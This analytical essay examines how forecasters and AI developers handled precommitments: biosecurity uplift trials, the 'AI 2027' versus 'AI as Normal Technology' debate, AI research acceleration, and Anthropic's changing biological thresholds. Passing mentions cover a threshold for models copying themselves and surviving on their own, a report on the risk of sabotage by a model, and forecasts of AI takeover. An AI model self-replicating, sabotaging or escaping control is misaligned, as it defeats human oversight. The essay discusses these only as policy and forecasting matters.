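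The last column changes the picture somewhat. A forecast that AI would slightly more than double the success rate lies inside the trial's confidence interval. So the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about the ratio. The virologists, who did worst overall, implied the smallest relative benefit, close to the 1.3 that Hong and colleagues' later analysis estimated for the core tasks. Their main error was to think that 30% of beginners could do the work with only the internet. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed.)

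Forecasters in the two surveys made opposite mistakes. They expected AI to need at least five more years to match the best virologists on a test, and to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did.

### Promised and actual updates

The second survey also asked for the chance in 2028 of an outbreak caused by people that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Respondents then imagined that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and said what various results would do to their forecasts:

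| Assumed success rate with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (and 5% without AI) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A higher success rate meant a higher risk, so a rate far below the 27% the forecasters expected should have lowered their forecasts. Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

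As a group, the forecasters moved in the direction they had said they would. If they had been as likely to raise their estimates as to lower them, a split as lopsided as 26 to 9 would occur less than 1% of the time. It is harder to judge whether they moved as far as they had said they would. By their own table, going from an expected success rate of about 25% to an actual 5% should have cut their risk estimate by more than half, but it fell by a third. However, their final estimate of 0.2% was lower than the 0.3% they had given for a trial in which 5% succeed.

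These comparisons conflict because the original numbers are inconsistent. People who expect about a quarter of novices to succeed with AI, and who would put the risk at 0.7% if that happened, should start near 0.7%, not 0.3%. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, since the table covers a 2026 trial rather than the 2025 one, the medians can belong to different people, and Parry and colleagues do not always specify whether an answer comes from the first round or the second. But the survey was supposed to record in advance how each result would change people's minds, and group medians can't show whether any one person kept to what they had said.

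The 30 people who did not change their estimates of the risk have not necessarily broken a promise. Someone who predicted the trial's result correctly, or who thought that the skills of novices have little to do with epidemics, had no reason to change. Of the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately, six (40%) lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group. This is odder, because the result should have surprised them least. They may have had other reasons to change, since three months had passed and they had seen each other's forecasts. Seeing those forecasts probably helps to explain why the range of answers narrowed so much in the second round.

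The fall in the median is also fragile. A footnote seems to put the original median of all 77 respondents at 0.2%, although the text also gives 0.3% for that group. Leaving out the 12 people who did not return may therefore have changed the median about as much as the trial result did. Counts of how many respondents raised or lowered their forecasts are better evidence than the medians.

### Why the later panel was still at 0.3%

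The institute began the second survey after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists. If the new panel had agreed with the first about how much that raised the risk, its median forecast would have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's median before the threshold was crossed.

This does not show that anyone abandoned an earlier forecast, because the two panels were different groups of people. The later question was also broader, since an outbreak could count on cost alone, though that should have raised the estimate. The later panel may also have assumed safeguards would be in place. The leading companies had added some by then, and the first panel thought that strong safeguards, together with screening of DNA orders, would reverse most of the increase in risk. Answers also spanned a 200-fold range, so a somewhat different mix of people could easily produce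 a different median.

Still, the panels gave similar answers where their questions overlapped. Both started from a risk of 0.3%. The first put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and the second put it at 1.3% if half the novices in a trial completed the core tasks. Two groups that agreed this closely about laboratory skill probably did not differ fivefold in general worry. The most likely explanation is that specialists gave the virology test much less weight once AI had passed it than they had expected to. That would be goalpost shifting if the same people did it without saying so, and a sensible correction if they had decided that the test was a poor guide to danger. Distinguishing the two would have required a second survey of the first panel, which would have cost very little.

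### How each side used the results

People concerned about AI danger took the virology result as a warning. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran cites it as evidence that models now outperform experts in their own fields. Teran adds that several leading companies have concluded that their models might help a novice build a biological weapon if they lacked safeguards.

Skeptics who discounted the virology test result in 2025 were applying a standard they had already announced. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), released four months before o3, argued that access to knowledge is only one of the steps that lead to harm. It also described a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with AI wrote no better attack plans than teams with only the internet.

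The laboratory trial put people concerned about AI-assisted biological risk on the defensive. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that some people said the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice, while others said the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found evidence for the second response in the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Without that evidence, the response would look like an excuse made after the event, because most forecasters had expected those same models to help a lot. The researchers examined a computer-only step in which participants chose materials for one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 77 AI users as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that many had asked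 for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

This weakens the claim that poor manual skill explains the whole result, but it does not show that AI would otherwise have made a large difference. The 29 who chose well may have been more capable than the rest. Only 18% of the AI group completed the core task of producing the virus, so even perfect advice on choosing materials could not have raised the overall success rate above 18%. SecureBio also has a stake in this explanation because it helped show that o3 had matched the virologists. But its explanation can be tested. If it is right, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models should find more uplift.

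The trial's results offer some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate basic skills, which a beginner can pick up in weeks, from expert judgment, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. In support of their argument, 55% of the novices without AI kept cells alive, a task that many had considered hard to learn without a teacher. The evidence against it is that about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though Active Site had supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

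Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, was the most willing to concede what it had shown. In a post for METR (2026), he wrote that the result had led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, and that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from the test scores. He also thinks that trials may understate what AI can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image. But he did not dismiss the result for this reason, and said that nobody yet knows whether trials give estimates that are too low or too high.

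### Whether to test knowledge or laboratory work

AI helps novices far more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions from several biology tests, including one on virology, with or without AI. The study reports that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate. This seems to be an odds ratio, because their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly a 3.5-fold increase. AI gave no advantage on long written answers about virology. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares this study with Active Site's trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because novices can copy correct answers from a model.

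Planning an attack falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had people with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with a model. The researchers had defined material uplift beforehand and confirmed it only for radiological attacks, so their biological threshold was not met. This is the clearest precommitment among the recent studies, though Amazon was assessing a model before release and had an interest in the result.

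Neither tests nor trials make a good threshold alone, though several developers have tied their safeguards to biological thresholds of this general kind. Tests are cheap and quick. When AI still did worse than experts on them, a low score was good reason to think a model could not help much. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, as Active Site's trial showed. A trial comes closer to what people fear, but Active Site's cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four new leading models came out while it was under way, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, companies had already replaced the models it tested.

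Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the test scores mean, and testing each new model in between. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results should make those safeguards mandatory. This approach is sensible for models that a company can later withdraw or restrict, but he says it is not sensible for releases that nobody can take back.

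Even a well-run trial with novices leaves out some of the danger, because trained biologists have less to learn and could do more harm with a little help. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), describes five cases in which Anthropic banned people who had used its models for work related to biological weapons. One case may have involved a state or military research group. Jetelina lists as an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time. Converting any of these results into a risk of attack also requires estimating how many people would try. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this conversion with historical cases and expert estimates.

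Active Site intends to repeat its trial. The forecasters' median prediction is that 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and a trial of the same size would probably detect a gain that large. But such a trial would have little chance of distinguishing 11% from the 6.6% of novices who succeeded without AI, which would take roughly 650 people in each group. If the forecasters are right, a repeat with 150 people will probably find no significant difference again, and each side will be able to interpret the result as it did the first.

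## The authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" look for a test

In July 2025, people with opposite views of AI's future spent two days looking for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed. They could not find one, unlike the biosecurity forecasters, who disagreed about what a trial would find.

Both camps had published their views that April. "AI 2027" is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research itself, each system helps to build a better one, and superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most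 likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

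The two camps disagree about what limits the pace of change. Kokotajlo's group thinks the main limit is how much good research people can do, so an AI that can do the research removes it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society. In their view, AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, which gives everyone time to respond. They also think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

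### What the two camps agreed on

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted the July workshop. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the others revised with Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

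Much of the essay is about "strong AGI", which the six define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. These are its main checkable statements:

| Statement | How firmly they put it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system beats experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | "Possible" | On course |
| No strong AGI before 2029 | "Probably" | None so far |
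| AI can't independently discover new science in early 2029 | "Probably" | Already doubtful |
| Until strong AGI, AI can't work on its own for long periods | Broad agreement | Already doubtful |
| Until strong AGI, AI speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | Broad agreement | Already doubtful |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Nobody would be "that surprised" | Too early |

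They also agreed on a good deal of policy. All six think that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful." The "or" lets them concede that the view is no longer useful without conceding that it was wrong. They don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to lead to superintelligence. But in a footnote they repeat an earlier concession that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself.

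Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave no matching condition. They think it more likely than not that AI will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. If that doesn't happen, it will count against them, but anyone who gives an event a 60% or 70% chance has already allowed that it might not happen.

### Why the next few years could not settle it

Suppose both camps give an 80% chance that AI will beat experts on every leading benchmark by 2028. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whether or not this happens, so the outcome can't be evidence for either camp's view, and the question's value of discrimination (VOD) is zero.

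The two camps disagree about what a high score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could solve software test problems at a superhuman level and still be unable to replace a programmer. Kokotajlo's side accepts a gap between scores and practical usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks of research ability as important evidence. Neither view makes high scores more or less likely.

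On strong AGI, though, the two sides agreed on the word "probably" while disagreeing about the odds. When the essay came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, so he is unlikely to have thought the chance of its arriving before 2029 was tiny. Suppose that he gave this a 35% chance and Narayanan gave it 1%. Both could agree that it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the evidence favors Narayanan by only 99 to 65, or about 1.5 to 1. If it does, the evidence favors Kokotajlo by 35 to 1. They could also have bet on it at odds that looked good to both. The workshop therefore showed only that the likelier outcome would teach people little, not that near-term evidence was useless.

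### Indicators of automated AI research

The six ended their essay by promising to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures early. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan warned against confusing six things that such a measure might detect: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion (self-improvement that keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence). The camps disagree mostly about the last few, but the first few are the easiest to measure.

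One easy measure is how much faster programmers work with AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used it to predict the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were already working twice as fast, that the excess of the speedup over 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

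The result depends heavily on the starting speedup, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, but a METR study had measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2. With the same doubling time, a starting speedup of 4 gives a date of autumn 2027, and 1.2 gives spring 2029. The staff's estimate was probably too high, and METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

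A second measure is the share of research work that AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But 0% of the work was yet at the highest level on Anthropic's scale, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task. A company could also publish how it divides its research budget between staff and computing. If AI were replacing researchers, the share spent on staff should fall, though it would also fall if computing became a bigger expense.

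Neither the time AI saves nor the share of work it does shows that progress is faster, because the remaining human work can limit the overall pace. Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Its staff, who had unusual access to the company, concluded that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

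Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. The joint essay's six authors had all wanted information about rapid progress to reach the public quickly, but the best evidence for deciding between their views is also what an AI company has most reason to keep secret.

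If METR is right, one of the statements both sides agreed on is in doubt, namely that other bottlenecks would keep AI from dramatically speeding up research until strong AGI arrived. Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as dramatic, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already reached that point. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) In a footnote, the AI 2027 side said it expected AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, which partly protects its position. Narayanan and Kapoor did not add a similar exception.

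The statement about scientific discovery also looks wrong now. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists two solutions to Millennium Prize problems in the same year, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The six were describing what AI would be unable to do in early 2029, and most readers would have thought that this ruled out what AI did in 2026. The statement can still be defended, because the six defined neither "independently" nor "science". Alpöge steered the Riemann proof, so it was not fully independent, and one could object that people chose the problems or that mathematics is not science. Claude also worked on the Riemann hypothesis for weeks with little supervision, which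 is hard to reconcile with the statement about long periods.

The benchmark prediction is doing better. By the end of 2025, the best models had passed the human expert's score on a test of machine learning research. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the hardest tests the six had named.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

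Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their forecasts often enough for anyone to follow the changes. The milestones vary, however. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder to reach than an automated coder but easier than strong AGI. The table gives each man's median date:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
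|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 because of events and because it improved its model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. A large part of the difference arose because the group expected research to speed up less before then.

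In February 2026 the group scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, progress on the measurable ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the fifteen predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The speedup from AI mattered most to the dispute, and by the group's own estimate it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

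The dates then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than expected. They now thought the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had required an AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year.

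METR's report caused the biggest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Lifland now expects a harder milestone at least two years before the date he gave in August for an easier one.

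They did not present this as a success for their model. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the model had been wrong, listed possible reasons and said they could not yet tell which was correct. Their new estimates also warrant caution. Several simply extend a recent trend, and the group published quickly, with a warning that there might be errors.

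### Public reversals in November 2026

Others also announced that they had changed their minds. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who had expected fairly smooth progress and lost the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause.

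Some had conceded before METR's report. In October Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, as had Todd, whose 2025 article had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

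Mowshowitz thinks many of the November reversals were overdue. AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months, so a report confirming it should not have been such a shock, and anyone who could see it coming should have changed position already. A reasonable defense is that AI companies profit when people believe their products are improving quickly, so the same figure from an outside evaluator is stronger evidence.

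Williams, who describes himself as a responsible AI skeptic, still doubts that AI will improve itself as quickly, or transform the world as soon, as Kokotajlo's side expects. But he grants that they are right about the direction, that they have a better record of forecasting AI's abilities than many of their critics, and that no argument he knows of rules out their view.

One person moved the other way. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but became less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are treating evidence about one step as evidence about two:

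P(superintelligence soon) = P(AI research automated soon) × P(superintelligence soon if it is)

METR's report raises the first factor. Those who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly dispute the second, because they think an AI that excels at AI research would still have to gather data and experience in every other field. Tadepalli thinks the report offers no evidence on that point. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration, which would weaken the evidence for the first factor.

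Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that these are separate questions but thinks the report bears on both. An intelligence explosion requires a loop in which better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI. Evidence that AI is already speeding up research suggests that part of the loop works, so Davidson raised his estimate of the first factor a lot and his estimate of an explosion moderately. His reading seems better if the question is whether AI will keep getting better at AI research. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because the bottlenecks they describe are outside the laboratory.

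### How both camps do on the three tests

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast when evidence came in, which is what a precommitment is supposed to make people do. Changing a forecast in this way is not goalpost shifting, so the three tests apply only where the project changed a standard. Kokotajlo's lower bar for an automated coder fails the first test because he changed it after seeing the model that impressed him, though he said so openly and gave his reason.

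The group clearly passes the second test, because it published both the 65% score and the failure of its model. The title of its November post, which announces that the explosion will happen in 2027 "After All", gives a little too much credit to a scenario whose lead author had a median of 2028. On the third test, the group's record in 2025 suggests that it doesn't accept only welcome evidence, since it moved its dates later when the evidence seemed to go against the scenario.

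The group's new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the group is urging companies and governments to slow down. If no superhuman researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the group could attribute the failed forecast to any pause or regulation in the meantime. It should specify now how large a slowdown would invalidate the forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed less. In their guide of September 2025, they held that their framework applied even if AI began to improve itself. In the joint essay that November, they repeated their earlier concession that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. This claim is narrower than the guide's, but Narayanan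 narrowed it four months before METR's report, so they pass the first test.

They also do unusually well on the third. In August 2025 many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and some took this as support for the normal technology view. In a heading of their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told those people that they might not have understood the thesis. The thesis is about how society absorbs AI, not how fast AI improves, so they rejected this evidence in their favor for the same reason they now discount impressive results.

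This consistency also means that little could count against them. They call the core of their thesis "a very weak claim" and report that many readers find it almost tautological. Narayanan has since predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs won't lead to a sudden break, because people will still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify. That prediction is bolder, but it can't be checked until AI has automated those tasks.

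The second test is still unresolved for Narayanan and Kapoor. In his September post, Narayanan denied that automating research tasks amounts to faster progress. METR has since estimated that progress doubled, mostly because of AI. By the standard in the joint essay, he and Kapoor should concede that AI sped up research more than they expected, or explain why the estimate is wrong. Narayanan also wrote in that post that true progress can't be measured as it happens and becomes clear only in retrospect. He may be right, but he could give the same reply to an estimate of a tenfold speedup. To rule out that reply, he would have to name a measure of progress that he would accept at the time.

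## Capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

An AI developer that publishes a capability threshold promises to act when a model reaches it, regardless of how dangerous the developer's staff then think the model is. This promise is harder to keep than a promise to change one's mind, because the developer may have to hold back a product while competitors sell theirs.

Karnofsky (2024) uses the term if-then commitment for a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. An earlier primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), explains that the best models of 2024 could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that this might change quickly, and companies and governments wanted to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily. People who disagree about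 AI can also accept the same commitment, because a skeptic who thinks models won't have the ability expects never to have to put the safeguards in place.

### Threshold, test and safeguard

The threshold describes an ability, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. Developers cannot test this directly, so they use substitutes, such as exams about laboratory work or trials with novices. The promised safeguards usually include filters that block dangerous answers and protections against theft of the model.

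Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In 2025 the three companies handled biological weapons roughly like this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Significant help for people with few resources in causing mass casualties |
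| Test | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests meant to go off before a model reaches the threshold |
| Safeguard | Filters against misuse and tighter security | Safeguards before release, and during development at a higher threshold | Measures against misuse and theft |

Each company wrote its own threshold, chose the tests and decided whether a model had passed. Scott Alexander misjudged a $100 bet in his own favor, and these companies have far more at stake. OpenAI could also relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards, and Google DeepMind warned that its measures might depend on what others did.

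### Anthropic's biological threshold from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is the easiest to trace, because Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and logs the changes. The policy groups safeguards into numbered levels, and "Level 3" is the set meant to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing or stealing a model. These are the changes that matter most here:

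| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | 1.0 | Requires Level 3 for models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" |
| October 15, 2024 | 2.0 | Redefines the threshold as significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds"; drops tests fixed in advance |
| March 31, 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a higher threshold, for substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states |
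| May 14, 2025 | 2.2 | Stops requiring Level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 24, 2026 | 3.0 | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| May 26, 2026 | 3.3 | Rewrites the higher threshold |

The October 2024 version made the threshold clearer by specifying whom a model would have to help. It also required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold, instead of relying on tests it had fixed in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

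Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken some of its rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one field to provide the promised safety margin. It then relaxed two of these rules. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse, and made the safety margin an informal estimate. Few companies would report a three-day delay, but Anthropic's decision to relax rules it had broken is relevant to whether a threshold will hold.

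The same version downgraded another threshold, for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Reaching it would now lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. This threshold is close to the METR question that ranked highest in the 2023 study.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards, eight days after changing the rule about insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, that they were more likely to get one by defeating the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the standard and excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

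Critics paid more attention to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company was treating Opus 4 as a Level 3 model without having publicly defined Level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards instead of types of model. But in the changelog, the decision to stop defining the next level's tests in advance appears under March 31, 2025, less than two months before Opus 4 was released.

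Anthropic passes the first of the three tests for goalpost shifting only formally. It announced each change before releasing the model, but it knew far more than the public about what was coming. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began preparing the safeguards because it expected its next models to need them. A developer that expects a result can always change the rule first. On the second test, calling the old policy outdated does not amount to conceding that Anthropic had missed the old standard. The third test is less clear, because the company also added thresholds during this period, including the one for state weapons programs.

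### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* acknowledges that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the new safeguards. Anthropic later called the decision to apply them precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. But Anthropic's own policy required the company to treat a model as having reached the threshold unless it had shown that the model was "sufficiently far below" it, so the safeguards were probably required anyway.

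OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

This rule is a good guide to conduct, since proof that a model can help someone build a weapon might not come until someone has built one. But a developer's decision to act on the rule gives other people little evidence of danger. Suppose a developer fails to rule out danger for 95% of models that could help a novice build a weapon, and for 60% of models that know as much biology but could not. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 60, or about 1.6. Someone who had put the probability that the model was dangerous at 20% should then raise it to about 28%. That increase could justify a cheap filter, but it is unlikely to persuade a competitor to pause or a government to pass a law.

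Anthropic (2026) came to much the same conclusion when it explained why it was rewriting the policy. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would create agreement about the risk and give it a strong case that others should act. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial with novices had not resolved the question.

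The rule also becomes harder to follow as safeguards become more expensive. Anthropic could filter answers about biology at a reasonable cost, so a false alarm did little damage. The safeguards tied to the threshold for automating AI research were more expensive. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

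### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped the general form of that commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do and, separately, what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

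Anthropic's reasons were that the evidence about thresholds was ambiguous, governments had become less interested in safety, and one company could not meet the highest requirements by itself. A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible." Anthropic also worried that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not happened yet. It said it could have made the policy easy to keep by defining the higher levels leniently, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

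The rewrite changed little at the lower biological threshold. Anthropic still promises safeguards at least as strong as those of May 2025, though it says it can't guarantee that they will always defeat new attacks. The wording is slightly narrower because it now covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages." The 2024 wording also included radiological and nuclear weapons and did not mention the scale of damage.

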